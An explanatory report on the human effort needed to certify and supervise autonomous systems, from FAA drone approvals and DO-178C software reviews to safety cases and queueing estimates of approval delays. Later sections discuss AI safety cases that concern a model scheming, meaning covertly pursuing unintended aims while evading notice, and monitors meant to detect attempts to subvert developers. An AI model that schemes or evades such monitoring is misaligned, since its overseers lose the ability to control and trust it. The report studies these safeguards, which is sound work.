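# Human decision-making burden in certifying and supervising autonomous systems

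## What people decide when an autonomous system is approved and run

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and software agents that operate a computer for someone. People still decide whether a system may go into use, and they supervise it once it runs. Both jobs take skilled attention, and a common claim is that this attention has become the bottleneck because there is too little of it for all the systems awaiting approval or supervision.

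### From first application to daily flights

The delivery drone is a convenient example, because the US approval process is public. A company that wants to carry other people's parcels for money, with drones flying out of the pilot's sight, needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135 of the federal aviation regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificate after a five-phase process. Going by the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, people make at least these decisions before the first paid delivery:

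- The operator chooses a site for its hub, and the local government decides whether the site meets its zoning rules.
- The operator writes a concept of operations, which covers the purpose of the flights, the area and the type of aircraft. An FAA certification team studies it.
- The FAA checks that the aircraft has an airworthiness certificate or decides whether to exempt it from needing one.
- The team compares the operator's documents with the regulations. Where a drone cannot comply, as with the duty to carry flight manuals on board, the FAA decides whether to grant an exemption.
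- If the proposed managers lack the usual qualifications, the FAA rules on a request for a deviation.
- The FAA assesses the effects on noise, wildlife and historic places. The operator may have to accept limits, such as fewer flights a day or a buffer zone around bald eagle nests.
- Inspectors visit the site, watch test flights, check the maintenance procedures and examine the pilots. The test flights may need a waiver of their own, because an exemption for use with the certificate may have no force until the FAA issues the certificate.
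- The FAA authorises the use of the airspace.

The FAA lists seven operators that have obtained the certificate, from Wing in April 2019 to Drone Express in April 2025. At each operator, people decide every day whether a drone is fit to fly, whether to launch it in the current weather, whether to call it back, and whether an odd reading in the previous day's flight records needs a closer look.

### The terms

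Certification is a formal decision that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. "Approval" is broader and also covers the exemptions, waivers and authorisations in the drone operator's file. The certifier is the person or body that judges the evidence and grants or refuses the approval. Assurance evidence is the tests, analyses, proofs and records that the applicant offers to show that the system is safe enough. The supervisor is the person who monitors the running system, answers its requests or approves its actions.

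Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous only if it decides and acts without human supervision, though they add that the boundary is not sharp. They treat certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with regulations. On that view, good test results can support the decision to approve a system but cannot replace it.

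Two further terms describe the load on people. Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's time and mental capacity. Utilisation is narrower and easier to measure:

utilisation = time busy with the task ÷ working time available

A supervisor who spends 30 minutes of each hour answering drones' requests has a utilisation of 0.5. Workload can vary a good deal at the same utilisation, because spending those 30 minutes choosing emergency landing sites is harder than spending them confirming routine landings.

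### How autonomy moves judgement from the pilot's licence to the system's certificate

Aviation regulators have long examined the machine and the person separately. The FAA's *Drone Delivery* (2018), a set of conference slides, lists design and production certification under "aircraft" and pilot certification under "operator". This division lets the aircraft's certifier leave much unexamined, because a licensed pilot will be at the controls.

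When software replaces the pilot, the certifier also has to judge decisions that the pilot's licence used to cover. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody wrote most of those decisions down. Designers of traditional aircraft assume that a trained pilot will behave professionally, and no system requirement defines what that means. They propose starting from the human licence, identifying what it tests, and working out how to test the same quality in software.

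Licensing requirements for people seldom translate directly to software. An examiner can learn something from a person's written exam because people have limited memory and must reason about the subject to answer. Software could store every answer and still be unable to apply any of them, so it has to be tested in scenarios where it must use the knowledge. Licensing also covers priorities between rules. If a drone is about to crash, its remote pilot should understand that it is better to warn air traffic control and cross a virtual boundary over empty land than to stay within the boundary and crash on a town. A certifier would have to verify that software has the same priorities, either by checking its explicit reasoning or by testing it in staged emergencies.

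Examiners also don't test people for abilities that every adult has. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, recognises a sound as bad without having heard it before, and would notice a missing wing. Fisher and colleagues observe that there isn't a sensor for every such "obvious" fault. They cite a flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

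Certifiers do not have to assess software for ego or temper, or check that an autopilot that works only at cruising altitude can land. Fisher and colleagues sort the behaviour they do have to assess into three layers: reactions (what an autopilot does), rules (the published rules of the air) and principles (what pilots call airmanship, the handling of situations that no rule foresees). Certifiers can test an autopilot in many realistic flights, and researchers have formally verified a drone's decision-making program against a subset of the rules of the air. For principles, Fisher and colleagues could cite only an initial attempt that ranked outcomes in a simple ethical order. Certifiers therefore have the weakest tools for the part of a pilot's competence that is hardest to put into a requirement. This argument is based on case studies and includes no estimate of the extra hours certifiers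 would need.

Moving judgement from pilots to certifiers also raises the stakes of each decision. A pilot's mistake ordinarily endangers one flight. The UK government article *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation* (2019), written after the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, warns that one software error can reach an entire fleet in an instant. A sound judgement about software likewise benefits every aircraft that runs it, while each new pilot needs a separate licence. The article also questions whether regulators can reach sound judgements, because they may lose their objectivity if they sit with the manufacturer's engineers and may not understand the technology if they keep their distance.

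The certifier's judgement does not necessarily end at approval. Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, compares a propeller with an automated lane-keeping system. A propeller's certifier can work from a defined set of hazardous effects, but no such list exists for lane keeping, where danger can arise from the way components interact with one another and with the road. Smith concludes that autonomy makes it hard to reach a single judgement at one point in time, and he expects regulators to move towards safety cases that developers keep revising while the system is in service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Under this approach, certifiers continue to spend time on a system after approving it.

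US drone regulation is moving away from requiring a pilot's licence. In April 2021 the FAA allowed UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, to use remote pilots without commercial pilot certificates. AIN (2021) noted that the industry expected to grow faster than it could recruit suitably trained people. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a new set of rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It reasoned that the pilot's role shrinks as autonomy grows and that the industry already depends more on technology than on human intervention (reproduced in DroneXL, *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained*, 2025). Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for safety and compliance and, where needed, flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*).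 Both would need training, but neither would need a pilot certificate. The coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation instead of flying the aircraft (DLA Piper, 2025), and industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional piloting. DroneUp, one of the seven certified operators, opposes removing the remote pilot because it believes established roles make accountability clear.

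Under this proposal, not all of the judgement now tied to the licence would move to the FAA. Ridlon, in *FAA Proposes New Rule to Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, explains that an "airworthiness acceptance" based on industry standards would replace the airworthiness certificate. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, describes responsibility shifting from licensed pilots to the operating company. The FAA would keep other decisions, including approval of every operator's area of flight, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

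### Four ways of supervising a running system

"Supervision" covers four jobs that differ in what they cost and in what they can prevent.

| Job | Time it takes | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One judgement per action, while the system waits | Any wrong action that the supervisor can recognise from the request, before it does harm | Errors that the request does not show; harm from a series of actions that each look fine |
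| Monitoring with a power to stop | The whole watch, whether or not anything happens | Trouble that develops slowly enough for a person to notice and react | Sudden failures; rare signs that the watcher misses |
| Answering the system's requests | One judgement per request, at unpredictable moments | Situations that the system detects as beyond its limits | Errors that the system does not detect |
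| Reviewing afterwards | One judgement per record, at a time that suits the reviewer | Patterns across many flights, in time to correct later ones | The first harm; anything outside the sample |

Fisher and colleagues give the operator different duties at the two middle levels of their autonomy scale. Under partial autonomy, the operator must stay engaged, monitor the system and be ready to intervene at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may safely look away but must still step in on request.

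An invented example shows how much the workload varies with the type of supervision. Suppose a drone fleet makes 60 deliveries an hour. If a supervisor approves every launch and takes 30 seconds each time, the work takes 30 minutes of the hour, a utilisation of 0.5. If the supervisor instead answers requests for help, which come on one delivery in twenty and take two minutes each, the work takes six minutes, a utilisation of 0.1. Reviewing one flight record in ten at three minutes each takes 18 minutes, and can be done the next morning. Monitoring takes the full hour in any case. If the fleet doubles, launch approvals fill the whole hour, while requests for help take 12 minutes.

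Answering requests appears to take little human effort in this calculation because people rely on the system to detect its own problems. That detection can fail, as it did on the Lion Air 737 Max that crashed in October 2018. According to the preliminary report, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall, and an automated system responded by pushing the nose down. The automation detected no error of its own, so nothing triggered a request. People can also miss a request. On an Airbus A310 in 1994, the autopilot partly disengaged after a child pressed on the control column, and the only notice was a silent indicator light that the pilots did not see.

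Monitoring may close these gaps less well than it appears to, because it depends on people noticing rare events. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" described this weakness in 1983. Operators also can't always choose the job that demands the least of people, since the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively.

### The bottleneck claim

The claim that human judgement holds autonomous systems back breaks down into three premises and a conclusion:

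1. Approving and supervising an autonomous system needs human judgement.
2. People who can exercise that judgement are scarce.
3. The demand for their judgement grows faster than the supply.
4. Therefore human judgement limits how many systems can win approval or run safely.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has defended a version of the first premise by naming human evaluators as one reason software certification does not scale. Fisher and colleagues add that regulators write standards for human readers, in statements that need substantial interpretation. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues considered it impossible to turn such standards into formal specifications that a program could check. Tools for reading and formalising text have changed a great deal since then, so their conclusion needs testing again.

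The evidence for the second premise is testimony from Smith, who writes that regulators need new skills, especially in machine learning, to know what to ask about a system and to challenge the answers. This shows that the skills matter, but not how many people have them. The UPS exemption shows that a regulator can also relieve a shortage by lowering the qualification it requires.

The third premise depends on what triggers a new judgement. Demand grows with the industry if every operator, site and software update needs its own judgement, but it can stay almost flat if one judgement covers a whole class. Drone delivery provides an example of each. The National Law Review counts 23 separate environmental assessments of delivery proposals since 2019. They took much time and labour and often delayed projects, and all 23 ended in a finding of no significant impact. The FAA has since completed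 a single programmatic assessment and plans further reviews only for operations that exceed its limits.

Even if all three premises hold, something other than the supply of reviewers may be the first limit. Part 108 itself is late. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a government shutdown and a reopened request for information delayed it. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, also cited the transport secretary's worry about tying the rules to today's technology. Hiring more reviewers would not have resolved any of these causes.

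A real shortage of expert review can lead to longer waits or less thorough reviews. Suppose an office has 120 hours of expert review a week and a thorough review takes 40, so it can handle three applications a week. If five arrive each week, the office can let two of them wait, and the queue will grow by two every week. It can also give each application 24 hours and meet every deadline. The shorter reviews would not show up in the statistics on waiting times. They would show up only in the detection rate, the share of real faults that reviewers catch, which the office can measure only by planting known faults in the evidence or tracing later failures back to what its reviewers passed.

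## Reviewing the evidence for an approval

An expert review combines several kinds of work, from checking that documents carry the right version numbers to deciding whether an aircraft may fly with a known defect. Airborne software is a good example, because certifiers have worked with one family of standards for more than forty years. RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, published the first edition of DO-178 in 1982. RTCA and its European counterpart worked on the current edition, DO-178C, from 2005 to 2011, according to *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018).

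### A DO-178C review, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer has written autopilot software for a passenger aircraft. The manufacturer and the certifier first agree on which regulations apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance. Regulators accept DO-178C as one way to show it, and an applicant can propose another. The two sides also agree on the software's level, which depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Engineers identify that effect in a system safety assessment before they apply DO-178C, according to the testing company Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The level determines how many objectives the manufacturer has to meet.

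| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result such as "the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements". An independent check is done by someone other than the person who produced the item. Choosing the level means judging how much risk is acceptable. Moving the autopilot from Level A to Level C would remove only nine objectives but 25 independent checks.

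The certifier next checks the manufacturer's plans for developing the software, verifying it and controlling its versions. This planning review is the first of four "stage of involvement" reviews; Rapita Systems lists the others as development, verification and certification. Confirming that every required plan exists is clerical work, but the certifier must also make a technical judgment about whether the planned tests could meet the objectives. If that judgment is wrong, the manufacturer may spend a year producing the wrong kind of evidence.

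At the development and verification reviews, the certifier samples the evidence because nobody could read all of it. The certifier might start with the requirement that the autopilot disconnects when the pilot pushes firmly on the control column, then trace it through the detailed design to the code, and also to the test and its recorded result. Matching the identifiers is clerical work, but deciding whether the test would fail if the code were wrong takes technical judgment.

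Sampling limits what a review can catch. Suppose the software has 2,000 requirements, and 20 of them have a test that proves nothing. A reviewer who picks 50 requirements at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 20. If the reviewer recognises a useless test only half the time, the chance of catching any falls to about 22%. The reviewer would need to sample about 280 requirements for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20. Reviewers can improve these odds by picking new or complex functions instead of sampling at random, but choosing well takes technical experience.

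The certifier then judges the gaps in the evidence. If the tests never executed part of the code, the manufacturer may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may be unnecessary. The certifier has to decide whether the manufacturer's explanation is right. The manufacturer also submits a list of known defects it has not fixed. For example, the autopilot might show the wrong mode for half a second after a restart. Technical analysis can establish when this can happen, but deciding whether to let pilots fly with the defect requires judging whether the risk is acceptable.

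Recording the results is mostly clerical, but the label given to each one affects whether the manufacturer has to act before it gets its approval. In FAA practice, a "finding" is a failure to show compliance with an objective, and an "observation" is a possible improvement.

At the certification review, the certifier looks at the manufacturer's summary of the work, the open findings and the remaining defects, and decides whether to accept the software. Formally, this decision is the judgement of acceptable risk. In practice, the choice of level has already settled most of that judgement, and the certifier mainly decides whether the manufacturer has met the objectives.

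Holloway and Graydon wrote out DO-178C's implicit argument for why software that meets its objectives should be safe enough. They found that the argument relies on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements, and that the reasons linking its steps are hard to discern. As long as the software resembles what the committee had in mind, a certifier does not have to reconstruct those reasons for each new autopilot, because the committee has already decided that meeting the objectives is enough.

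### DARPA's diagnosis

DARPA launched its Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS) programme in 2019 to automate the assessment of evidence. The programme's page, *ARCOS*, gives two reasons why certification in the US Department of Defense cannot keep up with the amount of software.

The volume of evidence can overwhelm even expert evaluators, making their reviews superficial, incomplete or unacceptably long. Evaluators also bring different expertise, experience and biases to requirements that may be vague or badly written. DARPA reports that the results are inconsistent across evaluations and over time.

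DARPA also blames the lack of a principled way to divide an evaluation into parts, so evaluators have to examine a component again in every system that uses it. For example, if a navigation module takes 200 hours to evaluate and goes into eight aircraft types, eight full evaluations take 1,600 hours. If evaluators could reuse the first evaluation and spend 30 hours on each aircraft type checking that the module fits, they would need only 440 hours.

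Evaluators have a reason to repeat the work, though. In DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019), programme manager Ray Richards noted that certifying a subsystem for one platform does not certify it for all. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its engineers reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a faster trajectory, which produced a number too large for the software to store. An evaluation is safe to reuse only if someone has recorded the conditions under which it holds and checks them against the new system.

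DARPA wrote both texts to explain why it was funding automation, and it gives no figures for hours spent or faults missed to support the diagnosis. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), an article on automated review, describes how the superficial reviews could arise. When an argument is spread over hundreds of pages, reviewers must first dig it out, a task that practitioners call "industrial archaeology". This effort may lead them to comment on the document's presentation instead of the argument's structure and content. Authors make the task harder when they assume that the reviewer knows the system as well as its developers do. The article draws on practitioners' guidance and, like DARPA's texts, does not report how often superficial reviews occur.

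### Why autonomy adds judgement

A DO-178C review works by comparison with requirements, and autonomous systems often lack requirements that are complete enough to compare with.

Part of the difficulty is specifying the environment in which a system will operate. Engineers can state the range of airspeeds and altitudes that an autopilot will meet, but they cannot list everything that a delivery drone's camera may see in a back garden, so the certifier has to judge whether the test gardens resemble real ones closely enough. With software agents, even the place of use may be unclear. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that covered "internal deployment". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not establish which teams would use the model and for what,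 or whether the term extended to all of Google and its roughly 185,000 employees.

Learned components cause a different problem. In conventional software, a reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights set by training on examples, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. The usual measure of test completeness also becomes uninformative. At Level A, tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. The code that runs a neural network may contain few such decisions, because it mostly multiplies and adds. A few images can therefore exercise nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing about which images the network gets wrong. The certifier must instead judge whether the training and test data cover the cases that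 matter.

People also disagree about what counts as a good decision. A drone with a low battery and a dog in its landing area can wait, divert to a car park or fly home with less reserve, and no standard ranks these choices. People also disagree about how much harm is too much. DeepMind's case concerned "severe harm" but did not define it, and DeepMind had written elsewhere that deciding what is severe is up to society. Barrett and colleagues could not review a claim in that form, so they adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Other reviewers could reasonably have chosen a different threshold and asked for stronger or weaker evidence.

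### How a safety case works

Safety cases are one response to missing requirements. They replace the fixed list of objectives with an argument, which the certifier has to judge along with the evidence. Holloway and Graydon leave words such as "compelling" and "valid" out of their definition of a safety case, because a document can be a safety case without being a good one.

A small invented fragment, for the camera software on a delivery drone, shows the parts:

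| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When it delivers in the approved suburb by day, the drone does not descend onto a person. |
| Argument | The camera software detects anyone in the landing area, and the drone stops its descent when it does. |
| Evidence | In 3,000 test descents with a volunteer in the landing area, the software detected the volunteer every time. |
| Doubt | The tests used only ten volunteers, all of them standing adults. |

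The reviewer can start with what the evidence would show if every descent were an independent trial. After *n* independent trials without a miss, the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

For 3,000 trials, that is 0.1%. If someone is standing in the landing area on one delivery in 100, the drone would descend onto a person at most once in 100,000 deliveries. An operator that makes 600 deliveries a day would reach 100,000 in about five and a half months.

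If detection depends mainly on what the person looks like, 300 descents over the same volunteer amount to little more than one trial. In the extreme case, *n* is 10 and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 26%, so the same operator could have more than one such descent a day. Both limits are the worst rates that the tests fail to rule out, not predictions. Choosing between them requires a technical judgement about whether the trials were independent, which a more careful reading of the test report would not settle.

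A careful reviewer would also notice that the evidence covers only detection. The argument depends on the drone stopping in time as well, and no evidence supports that branch. The reviewer can ask for stopping tests and for new detection tests with children and people lying on the grass. The developer can instead narrow the claim, for example by delivering only to fenced pads, or the certifier can accept the remaining doubt, which means judging what risk is acceptable.

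Specialists call such doubts defeaters. A defeater may challenge the claim ("the drone hit someone last week"), the evidence ("the log is from an older version of the software") or the reasoning that connects them, as the doubt about the ten volunteers does. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published cases into seven broad categories.

UL 4600 is a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products that the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It centres evaluation on a safety case, which the developer must write. The developer must also work through long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the case should address. An assessor then checks whether the case conforms to the standard, including whether the argument is coherent, whether the evidence supports it and whether the developer had an acceptable reason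 for leaving out anything on the lists. The assessor must be independent of the development team but may work for the same company.

UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and requires no road test. An assessor can therefore find that a safety case conforms to the standard without deciding whether the vehicle's risk is acceptable. The company, or a regulator where one has the power, still has to make that decision. The assessment also has a less clear stopping point than a DO-178C review, because the assessor can always find another doubt to pursue.

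### Evidence on how well people review

If certification now depends on people judging arguments, it matters how well they do it. To test this directly, researchers would give many reviewers, each working alone, the same safety case with flaws planted in it. They would record which flaws each reviewer missed, how long each took and how often the reviewers agreed. The studies described here measure only parts of this, and none gives a detection rate for human reviewers.

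The most detailed account of this work is the outside review of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a misaligned model could cause such harm only if it could act unnoticed as well as a top human and had a basic awareness of its own situation. According to DeepMind, tests showed that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

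Six reviewers with backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance and machine learning each worked on the case for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had not worked on safety cases before. Each read the document alone and noted concerns before the group discussed them, to avoid simply adopting one another's views. They then examined the scope, sketched ways the model could do harm, searched for counterexamples, weighed the test results and wrote three opposing arguments. Two members divided up the argument's branches, looked for logical faults in every element, and criticised each other's results.

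Barrett and colleagues' best counterexamples are to the first step. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody acted covertly in either case. Someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed, so a model might also cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. They also found that DeepMind offered no formal threat modelling or case studies to support its premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

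The reviewers were more favourable to the tests. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not robustly show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. They considered putting numbers on the strength of each piece of evidence, but reported none in the main text because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found the exercise a useful discipline, though its outputs were of little direct use.

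This review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in a careful safety case. It cannot show how many gaps they missed, because nobody knows the full list and the six reviewers did not produce separate verdicts to compare. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as exploratory research. Four person-months may not be typical, because the expert time a review takes depends partly on the quality of the application. The reviewers spent part of that time on material they would have expected from the developer, such as a system model and a hazard analysis. They write that in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

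A second line of work measures how people rate individual doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) builds on a study by Viger and colleagues in which AI produced 171 doubts about two industrial assurance cases. One case covered a car's adaptive cruise control (317 elements), and the other covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider (506 elements). Reviewers scored the parts of each doubt as 0 if absent or non-compliant, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable, and the article analyzes how far they agreed. Their task was narrower than a certifier's, because they did not have to find the doubts or decide whether the whole case should pass.

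Agreement figures need care in any such study. If two reviewers each pass 90% of items, they will agree on 82% by pure chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these two reviewers agreed on 90% of items, their kappa would be only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even high agreement would not prove them right, since colleagues with the same training can miss the same flaw.

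Researchers also have little public material to work with. The taxonomy of defeaters is based on ten papers, found in a search of work from 2004 to 2024, and on safety arguments that its creators wrote themselves for small drones. The search often turned up partial safety cases with no recorded doubts. Without a public collection of real cases and their known flaws, it is hard to train or test reviewers.

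The evidence supports DARPA's claim that thorough review takes skilled people a lot of time. DARPA also claims that overloaded reviewers do superficial work. This is plausible and fits what practitioners describe, but these studies do not measure it.

### Safety cases before frontier AI training

The same questions now arise for AI models before anyone uses them. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which one of the most capable models learns from rewards for what it does. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. It calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges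 at each level of capability. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the academic debate on safety cases for AI "nascent", although other safety-critical industries have a history of using them.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend isolating the model during training, monitoring its actions live and keeping records that nobody can alter. They also recommend that developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further training. A reviewer needs evidence for each of these measures, and has to judge whether the isolation would hold against this model and whether the monitor would detect the behaviour that matters.

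OpenAI has proposed that several of its own senior managers review the safety case for a training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The reviewers would include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case and for the response to incidents, and this would count in their performance reviews.

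A manager with a veto can act fast and has the authority to stop an expensive run, but has little time to read the evidence. The review of DeepMind's case took close to 80 working days of effort. Three managers giving two days each would contribute only six, so they would have to rely on summaries by staff, some of whom want the run to go ahead. Relying on the same summary weakens the protection of having several vetoes. Suppose each manager has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If three examined the evidence independently, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time, but if they all read a summary that left the flaw out, they would probably all miss it. Some of the reviewers are also responsible for the research they can veto, which an independent assessor under UL 4600 could not be.

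OpenAI has since added more reviewers. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases.

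Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months, up to 24 person-months if they work full time, or about six times the effort of the DeepMind review. It will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

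Outside assessors have the time and independence that senior managers lack, but they are slow by the standards of AI development. Apollo's work took four months, so OpenAI would have to delay a training run by that long to have the findings before it started. Otherwise the findings can only inform a later run or a later stage of the same one. Barrett and colleagues' review took three months for a single round of comments, and they expect developers to want something faster. They leave open whether a faster review is possible, and suggest that reviewers might have to join earlier in development.

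Training also changes the system while people are reviewing it. An autopilot stays the same until its manufacturer issues a new version, whereas a model in training may gain abilities that, according to its safety case, it lacks. Barrett and colleagues recommend specifying in a safety case which observed behaviour would make it invalid. Reviewers could then revisit the case when that behaviour appears, instead of starting over with every saved version of the model.

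OpenAI's guidelines have a related rule that if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. A staff shortage then delays training instead of letting the run continue unattended. But a person can acknowledge an alert in seconds, while finding out what the model did may take days.

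## Estimating the approval queue and finding what causes the delay

Thorough reviews take weeks or months of skilled work, so applications can pile up. How long an applicant waits depends heavily on how much spare time the reviewers have. The wait can be estimated with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

### How the wait grows as reviewers get busier

The simplest model, M/M/1, has one reviewer who takes applications in order of arrival. If *s* is the average time a review takes and ρ (rho) is the reviewer's utilisation, then

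mean wait before the review starts = *s* × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

A reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year and spends an average of 80 hours on each application can handle 20 applications a year.

| Applications a year | Utilisation | Mean wait (working hours) | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 240 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 720 | 8.1 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1,520 | 18 |
| 20 | 1.00 | No stable average | Keeps growing |

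At 18 applications a year, the average applicant waits more than five months for the reviewer to start two weeks of work. At 19 a year, the reviewer's workload is less than 6% higher, but the average wait more than doubles to over 11 months.

The formula comes from counting the applications in the office, including the one under review. In the long run, the office goes from *n* applications to *n* + 1 as often as it goes from *n* + 1 back to *n*. This makes *n* + 1 applications ρ times as likely as *n*, so the average number is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ). At a utilisation of 0.9, a new applicant finds nine applications ahead on average. Each needs another 80 hours on average, so the average wait before review is 720 hours.

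The model makes several assumptions that real offices break:

- Applications arrive at random. In practice, a new rule or a deadline can bring many at once, which lengthens the wait.
- Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 80 hours, the mean wait at 18 applications a year would fall to 360 hours. If the standard deviation were twice the average, it would rise to 1,800.
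- Nobody withdraws, and no application comes back for a second look.
- The workload stays the same for long enough to reach the average. At 19 applications a year this would take decades, so an office that starts without a backlog would have shorter waits for years.

The formula is therefore better at showing how sensitive a busy office is than at forecasting a particular wait.

Pooling reviewers shortens the wait without reducing anyone's workload. Two separate offices, each with one reviewer and 18 applications a year, have a mean wait of 720 hours. If they share a single queue, the wait falls to about 340 hours. With ten reviewers sharing 180 applications, it falls to about 53 hours, because an application waits only when all ten are busy. Each reviewer is still busy 90% of the time. But pooling works only if any reviewer can take any application. If only one reviewer understands neural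 networks, applications that depend on them still wait for that person.

### Telling a reviewer shortage from other causes

A long wait for approval can have causes other than a shortage of reviewers. The applicant may have submitted incomplete evidence, or there may be no standard for judging it. The law may require months of public comment, or a minister may prefer to wait. One test is to ask which part of the delay would disappear if the office doubled its reviewers.

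To find what causes the delay, the office would record when each application arrived, when a reviewer opened it, when it went back to the applicant and when the decision came. Time spent waiting for a reviewer to open the file, unlike time spent waiting for the applicant to reply, points to a shortage of reviewers.

The causes also affect one another. If the reviewer with 18 applications a year has to spend four extra hours on each one asking for missing documents, utilisation rises from 0.9 to 0.945 and the mean wait doubles to about 1,440 hours. Either complete applications or a second reviewer would remove this added delay, so it makes little sense to attribute all of it to one cause.

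### Waivers for drones flown out of sight

The FAA's Part 107 rules, in force since 2016, let people fly small drones commercially if the pilot keeps the drone in view. An operator needs a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) under these rules, and the FAA decides each request separately.

The FAA has been through a similar cycle with commercial drones. Before Part 107, it approved them by exempting them from existing rules, and it had approved more than 5,500 this way, according to the Department of Transportation inspector general's audit *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Part 107 then replaced these individual judgements with a general rule for the simplest flights.

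In that rule, the FAA chose a written exam for remote pilots over a practical flying test because there were not enough examiners and because drones differed too much for a uniform test, according to its *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025). This supports the premise that expert judgement is scarce, but the shortage of examiners did not produce a queue of pilots waiting for flying tests, because the FAA did not require them.

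#### What the audits found

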